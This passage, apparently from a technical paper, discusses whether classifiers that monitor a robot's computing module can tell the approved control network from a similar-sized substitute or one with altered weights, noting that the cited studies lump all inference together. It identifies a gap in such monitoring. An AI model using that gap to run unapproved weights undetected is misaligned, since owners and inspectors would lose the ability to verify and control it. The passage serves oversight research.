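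The classifiers above mostly separate training from inference, but the computing module in a working robot would normally be doing inference all the time. An owner or inspector monitoring it would want to know whether it was running the approved control network or another of similar size, perhaps the same network with different weights. Gargiulo and Kulp, and Rahman and Tajdari, put all inference into a single category, so their accuracy figures don't show whether a monitor could tell such networks apart.
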